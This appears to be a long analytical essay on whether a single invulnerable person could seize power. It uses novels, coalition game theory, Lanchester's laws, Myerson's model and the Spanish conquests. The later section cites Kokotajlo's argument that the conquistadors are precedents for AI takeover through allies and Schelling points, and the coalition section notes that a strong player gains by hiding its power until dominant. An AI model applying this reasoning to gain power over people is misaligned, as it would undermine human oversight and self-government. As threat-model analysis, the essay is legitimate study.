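The man has some advantages over a missile, though. Nuclear blackmail is difficult partly because few people believe anyone would kill a million civilians over a minor demand, and partly because carrying out the threat may bring nuclear retaliation. The invulnerable man could threaten to break one minister's legs, which is much easier to believe, and nobody could do the same to him. His threats should therefore work better than nuclear ones on individuals, but perhaps no better on whole countries.

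His limited reach hurts him most when he tries to govern. At ten minutes a person, he can check on 96 people in a sixteen-hour day, assuming they come to him and he loses no time between meetings. He could see all 650 members of the British House of Commons in about a week. The British civil service employs about 550,000 people, and checking on each of them once would take him more than fifteen years.

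A cleverer tyrant would choose his 96 visits at random. Each civil servant would then have about a 6 per cent chance of a visit in any given year. Logging, one of the most dangerous jobs in America, kills about 0.1 per cent of its workers a year. If the man killed everyone he caught disobeying, a 6 per cent chance of inspection could frighten a whole ministry. This is probably the best plan available to a man working alone, but it has two serious weaknesses. A man with ordinary knowledge can't tell in ten minutes whether a tax inspector has been sabotaging her files. And many civil servants would resign rather than take part, leaving him with an obedient ministry too small to do its work.

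Wells had used a version of this plan in *The Invisible Man* (1897). Griffin, a scientist who has made himself invisible, is cold and hungry and can't keep what he steals. He complains to Kemp, an old acquaintance, about how little a man can do alone: "to rob a little, to hurt a little, and there is the end." He wants Kemp to shelter him and help him begin a reign of terror, in which they would seize a town, push written orders under doors, and kill anyone who disobeyed or protected the disobedient.

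Kemp has already sent for the police. Within hours, people across the district have locked houses and trains and put food out of Griffin's reach, and armed men are out with dogs. Griffin declares in a letter that the town is his, and a crowd beats him to death the next day.

Much of this defence would fail against the invulnerable man, who could get through the locked doors and survive the crowd. But Wells assumed that the police could organise a district faster than one man could terrorise it, and that still seems right. Griffin also complains that, despite his power, he needs somebody to keep house for him and guard his things while he sleeps, and this applies to the invulnerable man as well.

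### What governments could refuse, and what he could still win

A government facing the man could begin by hiding its members. His senses are ordinary, so he could find a prime minister only if somebody told him where to look. The United States already keeps one cabinet member away from the president's annual address to Congress in case an attack kills everyone in the room. In 2020, during the pandemic, the House of Commons sat partly by video link and for a time voted remotely. It would be very hard for one man to threaten a legislature whose 650 members could meet from separate places.

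A government could also cut him off from commercial services. The United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, in August 2025. Guillou told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts, and that the travel site Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. The invulnerable man could walk into the hotel and take a room, but he could not also force the airline, the phone company and the bank to serve him, at least not all on the same day. If he can't fly, he would also need a pilot to cross an ocean, and the pilot could refuse or land somewhere else.

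His associates are his weakest point. Anyone who works for him, hides him or launders his money can go to prison, and his family and friends can be threatened. A government could also influence him through the people around him without hurting anyone. In Wales's story, Superman's charity business has a staff of two hundred, including lawyers, accountants and ethicists. Wales assumed that even an invulnerable man needs someone to talk to, so Superman's enemy Lex Luthor gets himself hired as his psychiatrist and is steering him by the end.

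Most governments would probably bargain before they tried any of this. They might offer him immunity for past crimes, a large pension and an honorary title in return for a quiet life. The deal would cost a rich state little, and he might well accept, since life as an outlaw, under sanctions and with leaders hiding from him, would be fairly miserable.

He could still gain a lot by threatening leaders in person. Threats would work best for decisions that one person can make alone, that take effect at once, and that are hard to undo. For example, a US president can pardon a federal prisoner with a signature, a minister can resign, and a general can call off an attack. A demand to reduce unemployment would fail because no single person can comply with it.

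Leaders also know that signatures given under threat may not last. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties denies legal effect to a state's consent obtained by coercing its representative. Courts in most countries treat private contracts similarly. Officials could declare an order signed under threat void as soon as the man left the room.

An episode from 1939 suggests that officials might not do this. On the night of 14 March, Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin, and Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, and a doctor revived him with an injection. He ordered his army not to resist and, shortly before four in the morning, signed his country over to Germany. The army obeyed, apart from one barracks. Most Czech officials then stayed in their jobs under German supervision.

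So people will carry out orders that they know their leader gave under duress. But the Czechs had a strong reason to obey, because German troops were crossing the border that same morning and resistance looked hopeless everywhere. An invulnerable man with no army could probably have forced Hácha to sign, but a Czech colonel 200 kilometres away would have had much less to fear from disobeying.

Removing a hostile leader would leave him with the same problem. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in about three weeks, with well over 100,000 troops in the region, and then fought an insurgency for years. The man might drive out a dictator in an afternoon, but he would then have to settle how the country is run, including who should pay the police.

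### Fame, votes and a friendly government

Holding office would solve many of these problems, because officials obey an elected president even if they don't fear him. The man would have advantages as a candidate. He would become the most famous person in the world within a day or so of showing his powers, and he could campaign in open crowds without a bodyguard.

His strength would not help him with the voting itself. In a secret ballot he could not tell who voted against him, so he could not single them out for punishment. He could destroy the ballot boxes, but that would not win him the election. Some voters would also reasonably reject him because he was invulnerable and no court could punish him if he abused his office. In a parliamentary country he would need a party with hundreds of other candidates, who would have to win votes without his powers.

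Arnold Schwarzenegger is a real example of a very strong man who used fame to win office. He was a champion bodybuilder and then a film star, and Californians elected him governor in 2003. As governor, he still depended on the legislature and the voters for almost everything he wanted to do. In 2005 he called a special election and asked voters to approve four reforms, including limits on state spending, and they rejected all four. Billionaires who went into politics have also had mixed results, as a later section describes.

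Philip Wylie's novel *Gladiator* (1930) follows a strong man who never gets that far. Hugo Danner's father, a biologist, injects his pregnant wife with a serum, and Hugo grows up able to leap great distances and withstand bullets. He becomes a college football star, accidentally kills an opponent, and then fights in the First World War. Later, while working at a bank, he tears open a vault to save a man trapped inside, and his employers fire him and hand him over to the police as a suspected safe-cracker. He tries to influence politics in Washington, gives up in frustration, and finally dies when lightning strikes him.

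Wylie assumed that Hugo would be decent and rather lonely, and that people would respond to great strength with fear and suspicion. This was a pessimistic guess, made before anyone had heard of superheroes. A modern Hugo would quickly get television offers. But Wylie was right that Hugo's strength would be little help in Washington, where he needed allies and patience.

If the man can't win votes, he could join a government that doesn't need them. In Mark Millar's comic *Superman: Red Son* (2003), Superman's rocket lands on a collective farm in Ukraine instead of in Kansas, and he grows up to be the champion of the Soviet state. When Stalin dies, Superman at first refuses to lead the Communist Party, but he changes his mind after meeting a childhood sweetheart. By 1978 Soviet influence covers nearly the whole world and the United States is close to collapse.

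Millar's Superman is much more powerful than the man in the fixed case, but even he rules through other people. He takes over a working dictatorship with a party and a secret police. Surgeons turn dissidents into obedient drones, and an alien computer called Brainiac becomes his aide. The drones deal with disobedience and Brainiac with administration, the two problems that a strongman can't solve alone. But near the end, Superman orders Brainiac to stop an invasion of the United States and discovers that he never controlled the computer.

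Without the surgery and the computer, an alliance is still the man's most promising way into government. The state would supply the people he lacks to watch and act for him. In return, he could protect its leader and frighten its enemies, and it could send him where no soldier would survive. He would not replace an army, because he can defend only one place at a time, and the combat equations in the next section show how much numbers matter.

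The ruler and the invulnerable man would have trouble trusting each other. The ruler could not safely fire him, and he would need the ruler's officials to run the country. Colleagues would also resent him. In *Red Son*, the head of the secret police hates Superman for taking Stalin's attention away from him, and later conspires with Superman's enemies. An invulnerable ally might become the real ruler of a weak dictatorship within a few years, particularly if its officers already disliked the dictator. A stronger state would more likely keep him as a privileged employee.

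Other states would also react. In the comic, news of the Soviet Superman sets off an arms race, and the Americans build a clone to fight him. Real governments couldn't build a clone, but they could form alliances against the invulnerable man's country and cut off its trade.

### How much force a good Superman would need

The man might want just one reform and have no wish to rule. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and a critic argued online about a Superman who wants to end factory farming. They used the example in a discussion of whether fictional heroes should seize absolute power to improve the world.

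Ngo thought this was very far from taking over the world. A politically skilled Superman might only need to pose for photographs with the politicians who voted for a ban. A less skilled one could damage the farms, perhaps by flying past so fast that the buildings blew over, which might not be illegal. The government might then try to arrest him. But if Superman couldn't use all his influence to defuse that conflict, Ngo did not think he had much right to impose political changes on anyone.

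The critic expected more trouble, because many countries would treat an attack on their farms as an act of war, and a legal loophole would only annoy them. The critic wanted Superman to negotiate first and offer trades, but to use military force, mainly targeted assassinations, if talks failed. The critic also wanted him to replace governments such as North Korea's and Eritrea's or help their people leave. Those regimes could hardly agree to that, so war was very likely. To be less frightening, the critic said, Superman should publish his principles, never act on a whim, and announce his plans long in advance.

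The critic has a strong case about North Korea. Negotiating skill helps when both sides can gain from a deal, and a politician who bans factory farms in exchange for a photograph gives up very little. But a regime that survives by locking its people in would lose everything if it let them leave. Some demands will therefore meet resistance however charming Superman is.

Ngo didn't really dispute this. He said he cared much less about instability in North Korea or Eritrea than about open conflict with the United States or other leading Western powers. He also thought the critic underestimated how hard most countries would try to avoid fighting someone who held nearly all the physical force. They might issue an angry press release and then do nothing.

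This seems plausible for a single demand, since governments put up with a lot from powerful neighbours. It is less plausible for a long series of demands, because each concession would teach Superman to ask for more, and governments would expect this.

Ngo's deeper argument was that someone who is bad at judging his own character can't easily tell whether he would make China better or much worse by ruling it. So Superman should test his judgement by first trying to bring about change without violence. If he said he was too sure of his plan to need the test, people should start to worry. Ngo thought that most people who could reform a government well with Superman's powers wouldn't need much force. The critic agreed but was less certain how much force the wisest course would take.

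The critic also recalled the saying "power felt is power wasted", meaning that a skilled person gets his way without showing much force. Ngo only partly agreed. He said that when force backs a law, it is often better for people to know, so they can see who really has power over them. A Superman who got his way through smiles and photographs might be harder to hold to account than one who threatened people openly.

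Ngo's peaceful route depends on political skill, which the invulnerable man doesn't have. He could hire advisers to tell him which politicians mattered and what to offer them, but he would have no good way of checking their advice.

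## Formal models of one strong player against many

Anyone who helps the invulnerable man into power has to consider what he will do once he no longer needs help. Game theorists study such problems by writing down what each player wants and can do, then working out what happens if each makes the best choice given what the others will do. Nobody built the models below for a superhuman, but it is fairly easy to see what changes when one player cannot be hurt.

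### Why three weaker players can shut out the strongest

The most useful model comes from *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin. Each player has a number that measures his power, which might come from guns, soldiers or votes. Players can form a *coalition*, a group that acts together to impose its will on everyone else. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' power, and it wins if it holds more than a fixed share, called alpha, of all the power in the game. Alpha is at least one half, and exactly one half under majority rule.

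The winners permanently eliminate everyone else, then play the same game among themselves. Only the survivors' power counts towards the total, so a player who was too weak to rule the original group may be strong enough to rule the smaller one. When nobody wants to eliminate anyone else, the remaining players divide the prize in proportion to their power.

No court enforces promises in this game, so a strong player can turn on his partners even after swearing not to. Sensible players therefore join only a *self-enforcing coalition*, one in which no faction is both able and willing to break away and replace it. A faction that could seize power may be unwilling to, because its weaker members can see that they would be removed next. One player alone is always self-enforcing. A larger group is self-enforcing unless it contains a smaller group that could take power within it and would itself be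 self-enforcing.

Suppose three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5 under majority rule. Their total is 12, so winning takes more than 6, and no player can win alone. Any two could throw out the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and would throw out his partner. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses, so all three stay together.

If a fourth player with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22, and winning takes more than 11. The newcomer is twice as strong as the next strongest player but can't win alone. He would win with any one partner, then eliminate that partner. Two partners would be no safer, because even the players with 4 and 5 have only 9 between them. The other three players have 12 between them, enough to win, and are already a self-enforcing coalition. They eliminate the newcomer and take 25, 33 and 42 per cent of the prize.

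If the newcomer has power 13 instead, he holds more than half of the total of 25 and rules alone. The other three, who could shut him out when he had 10, no longer can. Under a two-thirds rule, he would need more than 24, which is twice the combined power of the other three.

The table works out what he gets at several levels of power, when the others still have 3, 4 and 5.

| His power | Majority rule | Two-thirds rule |
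|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 39%, ruling with the 3 and the 4 | 27%, ruling with all three |
| 10 | Nothing | 67%, ruling with the 5 |
| 13 | Everything | 65%, ruling with the 3 and the 4 |
| 25 | Everything | Everything |

So gaining power can reduce his payoff. Under majority rule, and leaving aside exact ties, his share climbs to about 42 per cent as his power grows from 1 to 5. Between 5 and 12 he gets nothing, and above 12 he gets everything. A player with power 4.5 who doubled his power would lose his whole share, so he would do well to hide any gains until he had tripled his original power.

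A two-thirds rule removes most of this danger. Once his power exceeds 6, the other three no longer have two-thirds of the total, so they can't throw him out. Until it exceeds 24 he can't rule without them either, and he has to share. (At 10 he holds exactly two-thirds of the power in a pair with the 5. The rule requires more than that, so the pair just holds.)

Higher thresholds don't always protect more people, though. If the threshold rises from 50 to 58 per cent in the earlier game between three players with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the weakest player no longer has to fear the middle one, who has only about 57 per cent of their combined power. Together they have just over 58 per cent of the power of all three, so they throw out the strongest player.

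The invulnerable man doesn't fit this model neatly, because nobody can eliminate him. If his power were 10, the other three could keep him out of office, but he would survive and could attack them one at a time. His power is also hard to quantify. He is stronger than three ministers combined when he is alone in a room with them, but in a country of 60 million people who each have a power of 1 and act together, he would need a power of more than 60 million to rule alone by majority.

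### Whether real people shun a strong partner

Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, tested a related idea on 240 participants at Wuhan University. Each group of four had three weak players with 4 votes each and a strong player with either 7 or 9. A coalition with more than half of the votes won a sum of money. In both cases, the strong player needed one partner, while a weak player needed either the strong player or both of the other weak ones.

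In one version, the players agreed on how to divide the money when they formed the coalition. In another, they divided it afterwards, and a division needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. Under that rule, a strong player with 7 of the coalition's 11 votes (64 per cent) still needed his partner's consent, but one with 9 of 13 (69 per cent) could keep all the money.

When players fixed the division in advance, the two extra votes made no significant difference to the strong player's chance of being in the winning coalition. When they divided the money afterwards, the extra votes significantly reduced both that chance and his average earnings. In a third version the strong player could announce beforehand how he meant to divide the money, but this didn't remove his disadvantage. The weak players were willing to work with a strong partner as long as he couldn't go back on the deal.

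People don't always look so far ahead. In Hawaii, 132 undergraduates played a game based on the 2008 model for real money, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. In theory, all three players should have stayed together every time, for the same reason as the 3, 4 and 5. But at least half of the first few games ended with one player taking everything. Players with power 35 mostly proposed a partnership with the weakest player, who quite often accepted and then lost everything. All three players stayed together in about 30 per cent of games in the earlier rounds and about 40 per cent in the later ones. This suggests that a strong man's best opportunity comes early, before people have seen what happens to his partners.

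### The best shot in a three-way duel

In the coalition game, the weaker players must agree to act together if they are to remove the strongest. In a three-way duel, the strongest player may be in danger even if the other two never communicate.

In the puzzle *Triple Duel*, Smith, Brown and Jones stand at the corners of a triangle with pistols. Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80 per cent of the time and Jones 50 per cent, and all three know this. They draw lots for the firing order, then take turns firing single shots in that order until two are dead. Each man can aim wherever he likes, and stray bullets hit nobody.

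Smith and Brown are each other's most dangerous opponents, so they aim at each other. Jones does best by missing on purpose until one of them is dead, because he then gets the first shot at the survivor. That gives him a one in two chance of surviving against Smith, or five in nine against Brown. If he killed Brown himself, Smith would certainly kill him next. If he killed Smith, Brown would have the next shot, and Jones would have only a one in nine chance of surviving.

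Smith fires before Brown half of the time, and kills him. Otherwise Brown fires first and kills Smith with probability four-fifths, and if he misses, Smith kills him. Jones, the worst shot, is the most likely to survive, with probability 47/90, or about 52 per cent. Smith survives with probability 3/10, and Brown with 8/45, or about 18 per cent.

Taking turns helps Jones a good deal, but without it Smith would be the least likely to survive. If the men draw lots before every shot to decide who fires, Jones does better by aiming at Smith than by missing on purpose, and the chances of survival are 36 per cent for Jones, 35 for Brown and 29 for Smith. Amengual and Toral (2006), in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, reviewed duels of both kinds, assuming that everyone plays as well as possible and nobody forms a coalition. They confirmed that the best shot does not necessarily have the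 best chance of survival.

If bullets bounced off Smith, the paradox would disappear. He would kill one opponent on each of his turns and always survive. Brown and Jones would gain nothing by shooting at him, and shooting each other wouldn't save either of them. If the rules let everyone hold fire indefinitely, an ordinary Smith also has a reason to do so, because whoever kills one rival becomes the other's only target. That risk wouldn't deter an invulnerable Smith. Rivals of the invulnerable man would therefore have little to gain by attacking him in person.

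### One fighter against an army

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War period how much numbers matter in a gunfight. Let A and B be the numbers of fighters still standing on the two sides. Each fighter on side A puts enemies out of action at a rate a, and each fighter on side B does so at a rate b. The losses are then

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Lanchester's square law describes a battle in which each side loses fighters in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. Let A and B be the number of fighters on each side, and let a and b be their skill, measured as the rate at which each fighter takes out enemies. The quantity aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle, so side A wins if its strength, aA², is larger than side B's, bB², at the start. Doubling the skill of every fighter doubles a side's strength, but doubling their number quadruples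 it.

For one fighter against N opponents, A is 1 and B is N, so he breaks even when a = bN², which means he must be N² times as effective as each of them. That is 10,000 times as effective against 100 opponents and a million times against 1,000. N is squared because a larger group fires more shots at him per minute and also takes him longer to defeat.

Toughness counts towards his effectiveness, so a man who kills 100 times as fast as an ordinary soldier and takes 100 times as many hits to bring down is 10,000 times as effective. The equations also assume that his wounds gradually slow him down. If he fought at full strength until he dropped, he would need to be only half as effective to beat the same army.

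He could improve his odds by fighting where only some of his opponents can attack at once. The square law assumes that everyone can shoot at everyone else. On a narrow staircase where only one opponent can reach him at a time, he needs to be only N times as effective as each of them. If 1,000 soldiers come at him in ten separate waves of 100, he needs to be 100,000 times as effective instead of a million.

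For the invulnerable man, b is zero, so under the first equation he never weakens and cannot lose, however many people he fights. Under the second, the army shrinks at a steady rate a until nobody is left, after a time N/a.

It could take him a very long time to win, though. If the soldiers stayed within reach and he killed one every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day, he would kill 5,760 a day, and an army of a million would last almost six months. If they scattered and he needed ten minutes to find each one, he would kill 96 a day and need more than 28 years. Being ten times stronger wouldn't help, because he can already kill anyone he catches. He is limited by how fast he can move and how well he can find people.

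An army that knew this would stop fighting him. Lanchester's equations describe a battle that continues until one side has nobody left, but a government can withdraw and keep collecting taxes elsewhere. The man would need followers to stop it.

### Why a leader needs to keep his promises

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, asks why anybody would fight for a leader who might refuse to pay them after he had won. He imagines an island whose ruler receives an income R. Challengers turn up at random, at an average rate λ, and the ruler has to defeat each one to stay in power. If he has n captains on his side and the challenger has m, his chance of winning is

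p = nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ)

where s measures how much a numerical advantage matters. Fighting costs each captain an amount c, and everyone values future income less than present income, at a discount rate δ. The lowest pay that makes it worth a captain's while to fight is then c(δ + λ)/p. Captains will accept less from a leader who is likely to win.

In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year and a challenger appears every five years on average. A battle costs each captain 5, the annual discount rate is 5 per cent and s is 1.5. Rival leaders end up with 30 captains each, so each leader has an even chance of winning a battle. Each captain must earn 2.5 a year, so 30 captains cost 75 a year, leaving 15 for the ruler.

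The ruler's prospects in peacetime are then worth 100 to him, allowing for the battles he may lose. But if he stopped paying everyone, he could keep the whole 90 until the next challenger beat him, which would be worth 360. The captains can work this out, so they won't fight for him in the first place.

Myerson's solution is a court where the captains meet and find out if the leader has cheated any of them. The captains must be able to bring him down at once, which makes cheating worth nothing to him. If they could only withhold support in the next battle, cheating would still be worth 360. A leader with this kind of court can recruit captains even if his rivals have as many as 38, while one who deals with each captain separately can't recruit any if his rivals have more than about 12. An ambitious leader therefore gains by giving his supporters the power to remove him.

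The invulnerable man would find it very hard to give anyone that power. His captains could stop fighting for him, but he can win battles without them, so that threat would not make him keep his promises. Other people have less reason to rely on his promises the better he does alone.

He does need people to collect taxes and run ministries, which makes his promises to them somewhat more credible. The ruler in Myerson's model needs his captains only when a challenger arrives, but a superpowered ruler would need his tax collectors every week. That gives him a good reason to keep paying them, so they might believe a promise of regular wages. They would have less reason to believe a promise of a reward ten years away, such as a pension or the governorship of a province.

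He could also pay in advance. Under Myerson's assumptions, a ruler with no court can win over a new captain by paying him upfront what the captain would expect to earn before the next challenge, which is five years' pay in the example. The invulnerable man could make $292 million by turning a generator for a year. At $50,000 a year each, that would buy five years of work from about 1,170 people, which is enough for a decent private staff but very few for a civil service.

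Stalin and Ivan the Terrible seem to contradict Myerson's theory, since both terrorised their own courtiers. Myerson answers that an established tyrant can create so much suspicion among his followers that they cannot coordinate against him. But he thinks such a man could not have recruited supporters on his way up if they had known how he would rule, so they must have misjudged him. People would be less likely to make this mistake about the invulnerable man, because they would know from the start that nobody could stop him.

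He has one advantage over an ordinary leader in recruiting his first followers. Nobody wants to be the first to back a leader who may end up with no other support. In the example, a leader with fewer than about six captains would have such poor odds that the island's whole income couldn't pay them enough to fight. The invulnerable man could win the first few fights by himself, so his early followers would not face this risk.

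Myerson also describes a way to rule people without watching them. Two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If one claims the harvest and the other gives way, the first gains and the second loses nothing, but if both claim it, they fight and both are worse off. A ruler can settle the matter by naming one of them, provided everyone believes that everyone else regards him as the ruler. Each peasant then obeys because he expects the other to obey, so no soldier has to be present.

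If a country had no government, a famous man of enormous strength would be an obvious choice to settle disputes. In a modern state, courts already do this. A farmer who followed the strong man's ruling about a field would lose the field if his neighbours, the bank and the land registry followed the court's. To replace the court, the strong man would have to get everybody to expect, at about the same time, that others would follow his rulings instead.

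### Why an elite may fail to unite

The people who would have to stop the man also have trouble relying on one another, because each would prefer somebody else to take the risk. Economists call this *free riding*, which means leaving others to do what benefits everyone. The Anonymus Iamblichi thought the multitude would unite against him, but free riding makes that harder. Mancur Olson, the economist who wrote about the settled bandit, made free riding the subject of *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and expected it to be worst in large groups.

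For example, suppose there are ten ministers, and the man's attempt to take over fails if at least six of them refuse his orders. If it fails, every minister gains 100, including those who obeyed. A minister who refuses loses 20 either way. One minister's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly five of the other nine refuse. If each of the others is as likely to refuse as to obey, the chance of this is about 25 per cent, so refusing brings an expected gain of about 25, slightly more than the loss of 20. With a hundred officials, of whom 51 must refuse, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Officials who care only about their own gain will then obey, although all of them would be better off if they all refused.

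Powerful people may fail to unite against the invulnerable man even if none of them is trying to avoid the burden of opposing him. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that members of a regime can lose their influence over a dictator because they lack cohesion, even when he shares much power with them. An interior minister and a general may both want to stop the invulnerable man, but each may prefer his rule to the other's. He could encourage this by offering them both the same job.

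An elite that shares power equally may also be too small. In Myerson's example, an oligarchy of equals chooses to have 18 members, while a single leader would have 30 captains. The leader can hire one more captain at the lowest acceptable wage, but the oligarchs have to give each new member a full share, so they prefer to keep people out.

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on how dictators survive threats such as palace coups and the loss of their supporters. It describes dictators who give loyal people jobs that require competence, and who restrict the media even though this makes the bureaucracy less efficient. The invulnerable man could do both, but he would lose competent officials and accurate information, which he needs more than most rulers because he knows so little about government.

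Ertürk (2019), in *Elite collective agency and the state*, points out that a state's threats are credible only if it has the resources to carry them out, and that elites can influence how much this takes. The invulnerable man mainly needs time. If six ministers refuse his orders, he can visit them all within an hour. If 60,000 officials refuse on the same morning, he can visit only 96 of them that day, so each has a 1 in 625 chance of seeing him. A large revolt is therefore much safer for each person in it, although each is also more tempted to leave it to the others. The people who go first are in the most danger, and they need some reason to think that the rest will follow.

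### Which assumptions fit a modern state

Strong institutions can supply that reason. If a supreme court rules that an order is unlawful, or a president stays in office after his term has ended, every official sees the same signal on the same day. Officials still have to decide whether to act on it, but they no longer have to guess when the others will act. The calculation about the hundred officials assumed that each one's choice was a coin toss. If they all expect the others to follow the court, refusal will probably succeed, and the man will be unable to reward those who obeyed him.

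The 2008 coalition model fits such a state badly in other ways. It assumes that losers are removed permanently, but a minister who loses a power struggle in Canada goes home with a pension and may be back after the next election, so he can risk joining a coalition that might later drop him. The model also treats power as a personal attribute. A general's power consists mostly of soldiers who obey him, and a general with power 5 might lose much of it if he ordered them to arrest the parliament. The superpowered man could therefore win over the general without gaining control of the army.

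The assumption that nobody can make a binding promise is also wrong for most dealings in a modern state, where courts enforce contracts and laws protect the salaries of judges and civil servants. But these arrangements would not bind the invulnerable man, so his partners, unlike other people's, would have to worry about what he would do after they had won. The strong player in the Wuhan experiment had this problem only when the deal could be changed, whereas the invulnerable man would always have it.

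A constitution's voting thresholds protect people from a superpowered individual less than the model might suggest. The United States normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose a constitutional amendment and three-quarters of the states to ratify it, but these rules work only while officials keep treating the vote count as decisive. The threshold in the coalition model is a share of force, and no constitution can set how much force someone needs to win a fight.

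Myerson's model is set on an island where leaders fight battles, but it can also describe a democracy. He says that a battle in the model could stand for a presidential election, and he describes campaigns and elections as an extended court that includes the voters. A prime minister whose party can replace her is much like a leader whose captains can bring him down, and this makes her promises more believable. The invulnerable man could accept the same rules if he took office, but his party would have to trust him to leave when it voted him out.

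All these models assume that the players know how strong everyone is, but nobody would know the strength of a man who had just appeared. Officials might submit because they overestimated him, or a government might try to arrest him because it underestimated him. The models also don't show how often real conspirators manage to coordinate, which has to be estimated from the historical record of coups.

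The coalition model's assumptions are more realistic where institutions are weak, because losers of power struggles do get killed there and nobody can enforce a deal. A strongman there who is only somewhat stronger than his rivals has good reason to fear that they will combine against him, while an invulnerable one has much less to fear.

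## Historical cases of individuals and small groups who took power

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the best-known examples of a small group with a large advantage defeating an empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men and captured its ruler at their first meeting. Both men had weapons and animals that their opponents had never seen.

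In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to dispute the claim that nobody could take over the world without becoming stronger than the rest of it combined. He argues that the Spaniards won with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, only moderately better technology and cunning, and very little knowledge of the countries they invaded, all while constantly feuding among themselves.

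### Cortés and his allies

The Aztec empire collected tribute from several million people, many of whom resented it. On his way inland, Cortés met the Tlaxcalans, who had kept their independence from the Aztecs for decades. They fought him, then joined him. According to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the Tlaxcalans gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat to.

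Cortés entered the island capital, Tenochtitlan, in November 1519. By his own account, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. Some months later, the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, because his expedition was illegal. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack near the coast and added the survivors to his army. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out by night with heavy losses.

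The survivors reached Tlaxcala in July 1520. The Tlaxcalans could probably have killed them all, but they renewed the alliance. Other cities changed sides, and smallpox spread through the country. When the final assault began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so at most one soldier in eighty was Spanish. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000, so the armies that fought over the capital were of roughly similar size. Kokotajlo has said that the conquistadors beat empires ten thousand times their size, which is true if only the men who landed are counted.

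The historian Matthew Restall doubts that Cortés was in charge of the conquest of Mexico. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall denied that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed, and he goes further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). According to a review by the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra, Restall argues there that Cortés had been a follower before 1519 and later led incompetent expeditions to Honduras and California. In this account, the captains of several Spanish factions made the important decisions in Mexico. The Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned a massacre on the way at Cholula, a city that had recently deserted their alliance for the Aztecs. Moctezuma was never a hostage, and he lodged about 250 battered Spaniards in his palaces, near his zoo, as additions to his collection of curiosities.

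In *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, another review of the same book, Grunberg (2022) rejects much of this. He points to many archival documents in which witnesses say that the Spaniards imprisoned Moctezuma. In his account, Cortés consulted his captains but made the final decisions. Cortés also saw early on that many of the empire's subjects were close to rebellion, and he built his alliances on that. Grunberg puts the number who sailed from Cuba at almost 600, compared with Restall's 450, and the total number of conquistadors at about 2,100. But he agrees with Restall that smallpox and thousands of native allies were important.

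Grunberg seems to have the better evidence about Moctezuma's captivity. Restall's account also doesn't easily explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling if the Tlaxcalans were directing the war. Carballo offers a partial explanation. A victorious city in central Mexico normally taxed the cities it defeated and left their politics and religion alone, so the allies expected something similar from a Spanish victory. Spain governed much more directly. The Tlaxcalans had joined a strong partner without working out what he would do next, a mistake that players in the coalition model are supposed to avoid. They lost less than the model predicts, because they kept some self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century.

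Kokotajlo's own account also depends on allies. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described a military takeover as "a diplomatic process" of persuading people to obey. The winner offers a better Schelling point than his rivals, meaning a choice people make because they expect everyone else to make it. A small victory can bring him allies for a larger one. Myerson's two peasants similarly obey a ruler because each expects the other to.

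### The captured emperor

Pizarro arrived at a luckier time. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons had fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, was resting with his army near the town of Cajamarca when the Spaniards arrived. On 16 November 1532 he came to meet Pizarro in the town square, where the Spaniards seized him and massacred his guards, according to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*.

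Atahualpa gave orders from captivity for about eight months, and his officials obeyed them. They sent several tonnes of gold to buy his freedom, and his generals did not attack. Pizarro took the gold and executed him anyway.

This is probably the best historical evidence that an invulnerable man could control a state by frightening the few people at the top. The officials knew that their ruler was a prisoner and still carried out his instructions. But the Incas treated their emperor as sacred, and Atahualpa's men had killed his brother, the obvious alternative. In Mexico, the method stopped working after the massacre at the festival, when the Aztec nobles turned to Moctezuma's brother Cuitláhuac. Modern constitutions make this kind of replacement easier. In the United States, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president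 takes over at once.

Pizarro also needed allies after Atahualpa's death. Bravo Guerreira (2003), in *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España*, collects early testimony about two peoples the Incas had conquered, the Cañaris and the Chachapoyas. Near Cuzco, the Inca capital, a leader named Chilche approached Pizarro with three Cañaris and promised to serve the Christians until he died. A later Spanish captain led 3,000 native warriors against hostile groups in the east. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, a Chachapoya chief named Guamán captured an envoy who had come to recruit his people and had him and his companions killed. The Spaniards rewarded this loyalty, and around 1571 the Cañaris and Chachapoyas in Cuzco still paid no tribute. They also guarded the Spanish magistrate's house at night.

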